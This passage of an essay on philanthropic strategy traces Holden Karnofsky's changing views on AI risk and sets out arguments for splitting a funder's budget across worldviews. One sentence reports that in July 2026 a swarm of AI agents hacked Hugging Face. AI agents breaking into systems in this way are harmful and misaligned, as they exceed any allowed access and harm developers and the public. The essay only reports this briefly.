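| Argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, after the weight limit | +3 | +3 |
| Quality of the organisations she could fund | −1 | −1 |
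| Difficulty of telling whether the work helps | −1 | −1 |
| Conventional and expert opinion | −3 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | +2 |

Whether she is right to change her mind depends on why opinion moved. If people who understand AI studied the argument and came to accept it, she has learned something about its quality that she couldn't easily check herself, but if a celebrity endorsed it and others followed, she has learned very little. It may also be that the experts had never rejected it, but had ignored it or kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. Then the −3 was a mistake from the start, and she should replace it with zero, which is enough to bring the total to +1.

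### Karnofsky's own record

Karnofsky's change of mind about AI followed much the same course as the one in the table. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met people who worried about AI, and he could see the logic of their argument. GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. In the same post he said he did not consider the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, a strong opportunity for donors.

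He explained why in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016. He had felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas, so he treated its lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about it. He assumed the relevant experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

By 2012 he thought he had found the missing counterargument. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections:

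1. The Institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that switching on an all-powerful AI of this kind would turn out catastrophically with a probability above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety.
2. The Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, which he considered much safer.
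3. The Institute's scenario was too specific. He put the chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90%.

He also doubted the organisation's competence. It had passed up chances to test its abilities, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not answered clearly in writing.

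Karnofsky was rejecting an organisation and its plan, though he still called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a relatively promising cause and said that GiveWell Labs would look into it. But he gave the absence of endorsements a great deal of weight, and his main technical objection was open to challenge at the time. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator said that he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Another commenter pointed out that people might follow a complicated plan from a tool without understanding it, and so do what an agent would have done.

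### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no concrete reason to dismiss the risks, but were uninterested in the subject or reluctant to discuss it in case they seemed unserious. GiveWell Labs started a brief investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that people were neglecting useful work, rather than avoiding it because they had good reason to think it unnecessary.

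That same month, he published his defence of cluster thinking, in which he admitted that he had once dismissed arguments about the most worrying catastrophic risks as naive. He was recommending a limit on weight even though he had recently found that he had set his own too tightly.

The largest shift followed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared later in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools and agents. He had assumed that strong counterarguments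 existed, but a conference in early 2015 convinced him that they didn't.

Most of what he learned was about other people's opinions, since he already knew the book's main arguments. It was still good evidence, because he had made a specific prediction and it had failed. Some invented numbers show how much depended on how he interpreted the experts' silence. Suppose he began with a 50% credence that a strong counterargument existed, and thought experts were 90% likely to stay silent if it did. If he thought they were only 20% likely to stay silent without one, because they would otherwise have taken up the cause, their silence would raise his credence to 82%. If he had known that experts rarely look at such questions, and were 80% likely to stay silent even without a strong counterargument, his credence would have risen only to 53%.

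The book's reception then gave him a better test. Suppose the lack of a compelling reply from experts who had read it was four times as likely if no strong counterargument existed. His estimate of the chance that there was a hidden counterargument would fall from 82% to 53%. A second person, who started at 53% only because he had read the earlier silence correctly, would fall to 22%.

He also learned that AI researchers were becoming excited about deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. With these methods, an agent might be easier to make than a tool, and people might find it very hard to see how the system reached its answers. Both points directly weakened his 2012 objection.

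His general standards loosened too. He had believed that good ideas nearly always come from trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. Then he read about philanthropy, science and the Enlightenment, and found more successes than he expected from people who had reasoned their way to unusual conclusions. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used fairly simple logic to argue for equal rights for women and an end to slavery. This is weaker evidence than the failed prediction, because people remember the thinkers whose strange conclusions were later accepted. To check for this, Karnofsky looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields, and found some, but fewer than he expected.

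What counted as normal around him had also changed. By 2016 he was sharing a house with Beckstead and had come to regard effective altruists as the closest thing his organisation had to a peer group. He thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence. He may be right, but regression to normality has the weakness that its conclusions can change when someone moves to another city, and it favours working on AI in a community where everyone fears AI.

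Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explains that judgement calls drive philanthropy of Open Philanthropy's kind. The organisation had deliberately given a few key people, including him, a large influence on its choice of causes, so when he limited a view's weight too tightly, few colleagues could offset it.

### What the delay may have cost

Nearly three years passed between the critique and early 2015, when Karnofsky concluded that the risk was real. In 2016 he declared AI an outstanding cause, and large grants followed. Later progress in AI can't show that he was wrong in 2012, because he couldn't have known about it then. His later opinion can't show this either, because he conceded that it might be as flawed as his earlier one.

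Karnofsky's decision not to fund the Institute looks reasonable given what he knew then. Its director accepted much of the criticism, and Karnofsky thought withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving it. The Institute later improved its operations, including in ways he had asked for.

It is harder to defend his waiting so long to find out why the experts were silent. He had called the risks enormous in 2010, yet the investigation that changed his best guess began only in 2014 and took about five months to do so. Suppose that in 2012 a funder saw a 20% chance that the experts simply hadn't looked. If that were true, she would move $2 million a year into AI, where she thinks each dollar would do half as much good again. The expected gain from learning this one year earlier is:

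0.20 × 0.5 × $2 million = $200,000

A few months of interviews would probably cost less than that. Karnofsky did talk to friends in technical fields before 2012, and they often found his idea of tool AI intuitive. He learned from them that his objection sounded plausible, but not whether AI researchers had considered the risk and rejected it.

Waiting for respectability also has a disadvantage whatever the organisation. News that reassures one cautious funder reassures others too, so by the time she acts, the best opportunities tend to have money already. In 2015, after the book, an open letter and a large gift from Elon Musk, Karnofsky worried that AI might have stopped being neglected just as he came to see the case for it. After further study he decided it was still neglected enough, but a funder can't count on that.

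Karnofsky thought he had needed new observations to change his mind, and did not think he had been stubborn or committed some obvious fallacy. But he decided to be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an argument, to spend more time investigating odd but important ideas, and to require less proof before concluding that experts had just not engaged. He still refused to bet on an idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly. So he kept the limit on uncertain arguments and gave less weight to conventional opinion, which had misled him.

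### Forecasters who expected too little

Past forecasts about AI are another reason to question conventional expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated how well AI would do on several tests. When the Institute scored the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups of participants had given low probabilities to the actual results.

| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
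|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. People who took AI risk seriously could also be too conservative, as Cotra was about the growth of effective computation.

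If the funder treats each group as a single forecaster and starts out trusting both equally, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, which would raise her trust in the experts on the speed of AI from 50% to 79%. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to one. That ratio is far too strong, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains all four results.

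Fast progress does not necessarily make AI dangerous, since an AI that wins mathematics medals early might still be easy to control. But much of the disagreement between sceptics and concerned experts was about timing. A funder who has relied on the sceptics' low estimates should ask how much those estimates depended on expecting slow progress, and discount them accordingly.

She also needs to decide which outside view she is using. "Things will stay roughly as they are" and "the trend will continue" are both appeals to the past, but they conflict when something is changing fast. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than the trend in her main source, and extending that trend would have produced a smaller error. For AI, regression to normality should at least mean expecting a normal rate of change rather than a world that looks like the present one.

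### Checking for status quo bias

The funder can start by removing conventional opinion from her scores. In the table of invented scores, the remaining rows add up to +1 in both years, so opinion alone produced the first refusal. She should therefore investigate the opinion row first. She could write down the reasons she expects to hear for the conventional view, then ask several people who hold it and know the subject. If she expects them to name a serious flaw and they don't, she has learned what Karnofsky learned from the reception of *Superintelligence*, perhaps years sooner.

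*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) provides a second check. It defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. One study it cites asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

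The reversal test applies to anything that can be raised or lowered by degrees. If someone thinks raising it would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why the present level is better than those near it. Few levels are, so without a good explanation there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose the funder spends 5% of her budget on AI safety and an adviser proposes 10%. She objects that the case is too speculative. If she wouldn't prefer 2.5% either, she needs to explain why 5% is right. One good answer would be that she compared the last dollar spent on AI with the last dollar spent elsewhere and found them about equal. Another might be the cost of changing, such as hiring staff to assess twice as many grants. Bostrom and Ord accept the cost of changing as a reason, and use it to explain why the United States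 might sensibly keep its old units of measurement. They accept an appeal to risk only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, and their test rules out the answer that she has always spent about 5%.

Their double reversal test deals more directly with the downsides of changing. In their example, a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's intelligence, and a permanent therapy makes up for it. When the chemical later disappears, hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to stop people becoming cleverer than they were at the start. That suggests the therapy would have been worth having even without the chemical.

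For the AI budget, suppose another donor withdraws $5 million a year from AI safety and the funder replaces it. Some years later the other donor returns. If the funder would still want to keep giving her $5 million, even though the field now has more money than it originally did, she has a strong reason to give the extra $5 million today. That reason is weaker if she would continue only to avoid breaking promises to researchers, because she hasn't made those promises yet. She also has to compare the $5 million with the same alternative uses in both decisions.

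Neither test helps much with very large changes. As Bostrom and Ord note, a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point, so someone who rejects both 0% and 60% has little to explain. The tests also would not have caught Karnofsky's mistake, because he was not defending existing levels of attention or funding. In 2010 he wanted AI risk to get more serious attention than it was getting, and in 2012 he thought the Singularity Institute should have less money than it had. He was mistaken about why experts were silent, and the way to correct that was to ask them.

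## When splitting a budget beats backing the best guess

A funder who has checked herself for status quo bias may still find several worldviews plausible. She can give her whole budget to the one that looks best or divide it among them. In 2016, Karnofsky argued for dividing it, but he began with the case for giving everything to one.

### Hens, malaria and the case for concentrating

The main example in Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) compares two ways of helping. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies go cage-free could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys:

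200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for each cent

Someone who values a hen-year as highly as a human year should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. If she thinks a human year is worth 100 hen-years, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good. If hens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns achieve nothing. The two options are within a factor of two of each other only if a human year is worth between 5,000 and 20,000 hen-years, and it would be a coincidence if the right figure fell in that range.

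So one option is probably far better than the other, and a funder who only wants to maximise expected good should give everything to the option with the higher expected value, even if the worldview behind it is probably wrong.

The funder's AI advisers leave her in a similar position. Karnofsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that bednets avert a death for every few thousand dollars (The New York Times, *Transcript*, 2021). Suppose the figure is $4,000. On the concerned adviser's credence, the AI research programme from the earlier example costs $63 per life saved, which makes it more than 60 times as cost-effective as bednets. On the sceptic's credence, it costs $10,400 per life saved and is less than half as cost-effective.

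### Ten worldviews and one budget

Karnofsky's first argument for splitting depends on diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and that giving $Y to any of nine of them does an amount of good X. The same sum given to the tenth, the favourite, does 5X. A funder with ten times $Y could do either of the following, as Karnofsky works out in a footnote:

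- Give it all to the favourite: 2 × 5X = 10X
- Give $Y to each worldview: 5X + (9 × X) = 14X

If returns did not diminish, giving everything to the favourite would do 50X and would win easily.

She can do better than an even split. The best split depends on how much good other amounts would do. A simple assumption is that the good done is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.301, which fits Karnofsky's guess because 10^0.301 is 2. In the best split, the next dollar does equal good in every worldview, since otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar. Under this assumption, a worldview that is k times as good as another should get k^1.43 times as much money. The favourite is five times as good as each of the others, so it should get ten times as much money as each, which is 10/19 of the budget, or about 53%. The total good done is then about 15.7X.

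| How many times as good the favourite is | Everything to the favourite | Even split | Best split | Favourite's share of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X | 10X | 10X | 10% |
| 5 | 10X | 14X | 15.7X | 53% |
| 9 | 18X | 18X | 22.6X | 72% |
| 100 | 200X | 109X | 202X | 99% |

Once the favourite is more than nine times as good as the rest, giving it everything does more good than an even split. On this curve, the best split always does more good than giving the favourite everything, but less than 1% more when the favourite is 100 times as good. Even that may overstate the benefit of splitting, because on this curve the first few dollars given to any worldview are extremely valuable. If returns were constant up to $Y and followed the curve only beyond it, the favourite should get everything once it was more than about 17 times as good.

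Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the others'. In his example, helping hens could be 10,000 times as good as providing bednets, so he needs some other reason to think the worldviews are closer than that. He says he tends to see the plausible ones as "in the same ballpark of expected value" once he allows for doubts about his whole way of modelling expected value, and he compares this to cluster thinking. He is also influenced by the disagreement of intelligent people, who know the arguments for each worldview and still reject it. The argument for splitting therefore works only after something like cluster thinking has limited the most extreme claims.

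In another footnote, he suggests that unknown mistakes strengthen the case. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, and nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X, while another is worth nothing. Giving $Y to each would do at least 1,008X of good. Giving everything to the apparent favourite would do, on average:

2 × (0.1 × 1,000X + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5X) = 208X

Splitting is now almost five times as good as backing the favourite, because the possible mistakes have made the worldviews nearly equal. With $Y each, the expected good is 104X for the apparent favourite and about 101X for each of the others. But this assumes that every worldview has the same chance of doing the same enormous amount of good. If a mistake instead meant that a worldview was 1,000 times as good as it looked, the favourite would keep its fivefold advantage in expectation, and splitting would be only 1.4 times as good,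 as before.

Ajeya Cotra doubted that diminishing returns could justify splitting between worldviews. She told Robert Wiblin, in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), that diminishing returns apply much more within a worldview than across worldviews. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, may think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Diminishing returns give them a reason to fund pandemic protection as well as AI safety, but they would rather save their last dollar for a future opportunity than spend it on bednets. On the curve above, spending ten times as much cuts the value of the next dollar to a fifth, so spending would have to grow about 200 trillion times to offset a difference of ten orders of magnitude.

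### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky also doubted that the good done under different moral views could always be measured in the same units. His second argument avoids this problem by treating worldviews as people with different values that no amount of learning would change. He adapts the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and imagines these people negotiating before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others will fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns.

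Suppose ten people each care about a different cause, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive ten times $Y. Without an agreement to share the money, each person's cause has a one-in-ten chance of getting all of it, which would do 2X of good by that person's standards, so the expected good is 0.2X. If they agree to split the money equally, each cause is certain to get $Y, which does X of good, five times the expected amount without the agreement. The person who receives the money gives up half of the good they could have done for their own cause.

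This argument also depends on diminishing returns. Without them, each person would expect X either way. But nobody has to decide how many hen-years equal a human year, so the argument can work even when people think the stakes differ enormously.

Cotra found the basic idea compelling but had trouble deciding what the negotiators should know. If they don't yet know how dangerous the world is, people who care most about preventing extinction might agree to give up money in a safe world in exchange for more money in a dangerous one. They would then get very little if the worst remaining threat turned out to be an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone. If they also don't know how big the universe is, they might give up almost everything in any universe except the largest. Cotra had several ideas about what the veil should hide but found none decisive.

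### When the disagreement is about facts

The agreement makes much less sense for people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Both AI advisers want to prevent human extinction. If they didn't know which of them would turn out to be the sceptic, they would want to allocate the money according to the best available estimate of the risk. Similarly, two doctors who disagree about which drug will cure a patient don't want to give half a dose of each.

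The advisers disagree mostly about facts, although disputes about AI funding can look like moral disputes about how much future people count. The earlier cost estimates included only the 8 billion people who might die in a catastrophe. At the concerned adviser's estimate of the risk, the research programme beats bednets even if future generations count for nothing, while at the sceptic's estimate it loses unless they count for something. How much future people count therefore changes the decision only if the risk is close to the sceptic's estimate.

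If the funder can settle on one credence, an ordinary expected-value calculation can justify splitting her money, without separate worldviews. The geometric average of the advisers' credences put the AI programme at about $807 per life, roughly five times as cost-effective as bednets. If those are her only two options and their returns diminish along the same curve, she should give the programme about 91% of the budget. The simple average, at $124 per life, would raise this to about 99%, so the choice of average still matters.

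A disagreement about method is harder to classify. The advisers may differ because one trusts arguments with several steps and the other trusts historical trends. In principle one approach is better for forecasting AI, so this is closer to a factual dispute than a clash of values, but the funder can't expect evidence to settle it soon. Cotra similarly describes the staff who worked on near-term causes as caring about future generations but being uncomfortable letting one philosophical argument displace every other goal.

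### Keeping options open

Karnofsky's argument from option value applies much better to factual disagreements. He had recently changed his mind about three important questions, and he thought that in ten years a worldview other than the one he then favoured might look much stronger than the rest. If Open Philanthropy already had staff who understood the causes that worldview supported, it could quickly give more to those causes.

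Suppose the funder spends $2 million a year for five years on a small AI programme that, as far as she can tell now, does half as much good per dollar as bednets. She gives up the equivalent of $5 million spent on bednets. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by then AI will look three times as good as bednets, in which case having a team will let her move $30 million into AI a year sooner. The expected gain, measured in bednet spending, is:

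0.20 × (3 − 1) × $30 million = $12 million

These figures justify the programme, but not a much bigger one. Doubling its budget wouldn't necessarily make her any quicker to expand. Karnofsky thought that having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback, brought a huge benefit, and that adding more staff usually brought rapidly diminishing returns. Option value is therefore a good reason to run a small programme in several causes, but a weak reason to give each one a large share of the money. Option value also depends on evidence arriving while money can still help, which may not happen if AI advances as fast as the concerned adviser expects.

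Hiring limits which options a funder can keep open. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that many of Open Philanthropy's causes had been shaped by whether it could find the right person to lead the work. It also wanted to try several kinds of philanthropy early on, so some of the variety in its giving came from recruitment and experiment rather than from a judgement about worldviews.

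Funding an organisation early can also help in an emergency. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was at first a bit sceptical of its focus on newer issues such as AI risk. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One of the two key organisations OpenAI called on afterwards was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start and still funds. Nobody could have set up an experienced research group in the days after the attack. But this is one success, chosen with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how often early funding helps.

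### Other donors and a fairer record

Working on several causes can also make a funder more useful to other donors. Karnofsky thought many people shared Open Philanthropy's values but had different best guesses about whether, say, scientific research or preventing catastrophes did more good. An organisation that acted only on its own best guess would mainly help donors who agreed with it.

Cari Tuna, who with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provides most of the organisation's money, told Stanford PACS, a centre for research on philanthropy, that they had always meant to share its research with other donors. She said it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. The total that year was over $1 billion, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Other donors do use the organisation, then, but these figures don't show how many came because it covered several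 worldviews. The benefit doesn't depend on whether donors disagree about facts or values, but only a funder who advises others can get it.

A mixed portfolio also gives a fairer test of the funder's judgement. Open Philanthropy often backed causes, including AI risk, that it thought would probably fail. If a skilled funder has a 20% chance of a major success in each cause, she has an 80% chance of failing when she backs only one, but about an 11% chance of having no successes when she backs ten independent causes. A less skilled funder with a 5% chance in each cause would have no successes in ten about 60% of the time. Ten failures are almost six times as likely for the less skilled funder, so they would be quite strong evidence of poor judgement, whereas a single failure would be very weak evidence.

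Karnofsky warned that ten causes is a small number and that the same kind of reasoning lies behind all of them, so their results aren't really independent. The test is even weaker for AI. Kahneman and Klein argued that expertise is often patchy, so a funder who has chosen successful animal welfare campaigns may still be wrong about AI. Her successes would give outsiders more reason to trust her general approach, but she couldn't use them to decide which adviser to believe.

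Karnofsky mentions some smaller benefits. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another, journalists can understand the organisation's values more easily, and a varied organisation is a more interesting place to work. He says the last of these would not justify diversification by itself.

### Later defences

Coefficient Giving kept the idea of worldview diversification after changing its name. In a late 2025 newsletter, Klemin lists it among the concepts "essential to our grantmaking".

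Berger, then co-chief executive, gave his own defence in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). He told Wiblin that a cause's internal logic can be compelling but "a little bit totalizing", so that anyone who accepts it seems bound to give it everything. A funder who assigns probabilities to different views about hens and multiplies them out will probably give hens either her whole budget or nothing. Berger thought both answers were mistaken, and that a funder could accept only part of the argument.

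In the hen example, a small change in one estimate can move the whole budget. If returns are constant, a funder who thinks a human year is worth 9,000 hen-years should give everything to hens, and one who thinks it is worth 11,000 should give everything to bednets. No one can judge the figure that precisely. With diminishing returns along Karnofsky's curve, the same change would only cut the hens' share from about 54% to 47%. But if a funder thinks a human year is worth 100 hen-years, the curve still gives hens more than 99% of the budget. Berger's objection to giving everything to one option therefore rests on more than diminishing returns, and a funder who thinks the large difference in value is real can reasonably ask why she should ignore it.

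Karnofsky gave Klein a similar answer. He found it useful to put probabilities on uncertain claims, but when this implied that Open Philanthropy should be "all in" on one thing, the organisation would refuse and divide its money among buckets with different philosophies. He said it would never be exclusively longtermist. He also pointed out that a funder that spent 10% of its budget on farm animals could become the largest in the field and transform it. If future generations conclude that factory farming was a terrible wrong, the funder will have done a great deal about it without having bet its whole budget on that conclusion.

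Cotra's defence was more about the institution. She saw Open Philanthropy as a bet on a new kind of giving that was thoughtful, broadly utilitarian and willing to follow arguments a long way. She didn't want to tie that bet to one very specific philosophical conclusion. If the organisation put all its money into work whose results might not appear in anyone's lifetime, it could look like a failure and discredit the approach. She was not sure there was a rigorous philosophical case for holding back. But after longtermist reasoning led her to arguments that humanity is probably doomed or is living in a computer simulation, she became more sympathetic to people who had stopped following it earlier.

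Her argument applies to factual disagreements as well as moral ones, but mainly if the AI sceptics are right. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, a funder who gave everything to AI safety will have wasted her money and perhaps put other donors off careful reasoning. If AI is as dangerous as the concerned adviser fears, the money a funder kept back to protect her reputation might have helped to prevent a catastrophe. The funder therefore still needs some estimate of the risk before she can decide how much her reputation is worth.

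### When not to diversify

Karnofsky recommends worldview diversification for large funders, especially those who could transform several causes that different worldviews favour. He says it makes no sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. If a cause already receives $50 million a year, another $100,000 increases its funding by only 0.2%, which on the curve above lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.14%, so a small donor who thinks this cause is even 1% better than the alternatives should give it their whole budget.

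He also makes an exception for anyone who is very sure that one cause beats all the others by a wide margin. If the funder's concerned adviser had the $100 million and fully trusted his own estimate, the exception would apply and he should put it all into AI safety. A funder who shares his confidence should do the same, however large her budget, unless AI safety runs out of work worth funding. How soon that happens is also a matter of judgement. For example, Berger said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well under its budget because it didn't know where to put the money.

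## Setting each worldview's share

Once a large funder has decided to split her budget, she has to choose the shares. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, described how his organisation hoped to do this. He called the approach tentative and didn't number its steps, but they amount to these:

1. List the worldviews that deserve money.
2. Choose a rule for dividing the budget among them.
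3. Put each share in a bucket and spend it by that worldview's own standards.
4. Allow exceptions where the rule would miss something important.
5. Review the shares from time to time.

Before this, Open Philanthropy had leaned towards a single benchmark for all its giving, the good it expected its "last dollar" to do. Under the new plan, staff would compare each grant with the last dollar in the same bucket. A longtermist grant for AI safety would have to beat the weakest longtermist grant, perhaps one for pandemic preparedness, but it wouldn't have to beat bednets. This also suited the staff, because a specialist in one field usually can't compare its grants with those in every other field.

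### Three worldviews and a problem with units

Karnofsky built his list by asking whether animals matter much compared with humans and whether effects on the distant future should dominate. The answers give four combinations. He merged the two longtermist ones because he thought both could judge grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. That left a longtermist worldview, a near-termist one that counts only humans, and a near-termist one that also counts animals.

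Karnofsky saw a technical problem with simply assigning these views probabilities and averaging them, which is that the result depends on the unit used. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. On average, a chicken then counts for 0.5% as much as a human. But she could also measure a human's value in chickens. A human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. If that number is a million, the average is 500,050 chickens, so a chicken counts for about 0.0002% as much as a human, roughly 2,500 times less than in the first calculation. Karnofsky found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

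He also pointed out that some people ignore animals in their giving because they distrust explicit guesses about how much a chicken matters. A funder who sets the share for animals by multiplying such guesses has assumed that those people are wrong.

Neither problem has much to do with the dispute between the funder's two AI advisers, who both count human lives and disagree mainly about facts. Karnofsky similarly thought ordinary expected-value reasoning was appropriate for the factual question of whether animals are conscious, and reserved separate buckets for disputes about values and method. His three worldviews therefore don't give each adviser a separate bucket. The longtermist bucket would pay for most AI work, and its managers would still have to decide which adviser to believe.

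### What makes a share larger

The simplest rule is to give every worldview an equal share. Karnofsky called this rule blunt and unprincipled, but he used it as a starting point and listed several reasons to depart from it.

One option is for a funder to set each worldview's share in proportion to her credence in it, meaning the probability that she would endorse it after long, careful reflection.

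A worldview's share can also depend on how much is at stake if it is correct. In Karnofsky's example, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but if B is correct, its best grants do 1,000 times as much good as A's best grants would if A were correct. Dividing the budget by credence would give B 20%. Maximising expected value, on the curve of diminishing returns from the previous section, would give it more than 99.9%. Karnofsky expected to end up somewhere in between but gave no formula for setting the share.

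He also returned to his idea of worldviews negotiating behind a veil of ignorance. Before anyone had studied the risks, longtermists and near-termists might have agreed that longtermists would get extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years proved to be above some level, and that near-termists would get extra if it proved to be below another. The funder now honours the deal they would have made, which is called a "fairness agreement". Under such an agreement, the longtermist bucket grows if opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk prove surprisingly good.

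Karnofsky thought AI might be such a surprise, since transformative AI in the near future would make this an unusually important time. But the funder can't apply the agreement without estimating the risk. If she used the concerned adviser's estimate of 20%, the longtermists would probably be owed more money, and if she used the sceptic's 0.12%, they might owe some. She would also have to decide how much risk somebody who knew nothing about AI would have expected, and it's hard to see how she could check her answer.

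The last reason applies to single grants. Under the "outlier opportunities" principle, a funder should accept an ordinary loss by the standards of one plausible worldview in order to do an extraordinary amount of good by the standards of another. Karnofsky's invented example has three options:

| Option | Human life-years improved per dollar, counting a chicken at 0.5% of a human |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | 0.002 |
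| An unusual chance to treat a rare disease, costing $1 million | 2 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 5 |

The treatment is 1,000 times as good as the usual ways of helping people, but only 40% as good as the campaigns. He thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway. By the calculation in the table, funding it sacrifices 3 million life-years, so a funder who fully trusts the 0.5% figure should refuse. The principle makes sense only if she doubts that the two kinds of good can be measured on one scale.

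Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent on any worldview might often count as an outlier, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants. Like option value, this is a reason to give each worldview a minimum share, but it is little help in deciding how to divide the rest.

### The provisional figures

Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for longtermist work, including AI. He was sceptical of the moral view that most favours longtermism, which gives great weight to creating happy future people. But he thought that the view might be right, that the stakes would be enormous if it was, and that other philanthropists were largely neglecting the best opportunities.

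About 10% would go to what he called "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic or speculative claims. No worldview on his list required this. He thought a costly commitment to obvious good works would give others reason to trust the organisation's motives, and his fellow board members thought it would make them worry less about deceiving themselves. He considered less than 1% clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large, as long as less straightforward grants seemed likely to do far more good.

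He also wanted at least $50 million a year for policy and another $50 million for scientific research, for at least five years or so, to attract good advisers and build experience. These sums could overlap with the worldview buckets. A grant for pandemic research, for example, could count as both science and longtermist work. He expected a substantial allocation to farm animal welfare but gave no percentage.

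To turn the 10% share for straightforward charity into a dollar amount, Open Philanthropy divided it in half. One half was 5% of each year's giving, because a reputation for ordinary generosity needs renewing. The other half was 5% of all capital, to spend whenever it would do the most good. GiveWell could choose to spend this second half over as little as five years or more than 50, and it chose a pace near the fast end. After subtracting support for GiveWell itself and some other grants, and checking that the change from the previous year wasn't too abrupt, Open Philanthropy settled on $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

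The larger shares depended more on personal judgement. Karnofsky planned to have interested staff write down their preferred allocations, perhaps with their credences and other key figures in a shared spreadsheet that showed the medians. Tuna and Moskovitz, as the funders, would make the final decision.

### Were these the right worldviews?

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports worldview diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy chose its worldviews badly. On his reading, its buckets depend on whether humans matter more than animals just because they are human, and on whether only people alive today count. He doesn't find either question especially uncertain. He therefore thinks the bucket for near-term help to humans lacks a good foundation, though he believes the global health charities it funds deserve support. A consistent near-termist might put vast numbers of shrimp ahead of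 poor people, which supporters of those charities don't intend.

Chappell would keep roughly the same causes but justify them differently:

- **Pure suffering reduction** would cover animal welfare.
- **Reliable global capacity growth** would cover global health, because healthy people go on to work, learn and help others.
- **High-impact long shots** would cover efforts to prevent extinction.

The funder would then set each worldview's share based on how far she trusts explicit estimates of expected value and how much good she thinks comes indirectly from improving human lives. Some kinds of help would move to a different bucket. For example, care for the dying does little for a society's future capacity, so Chappell would make it compete with animal welfare for funding.

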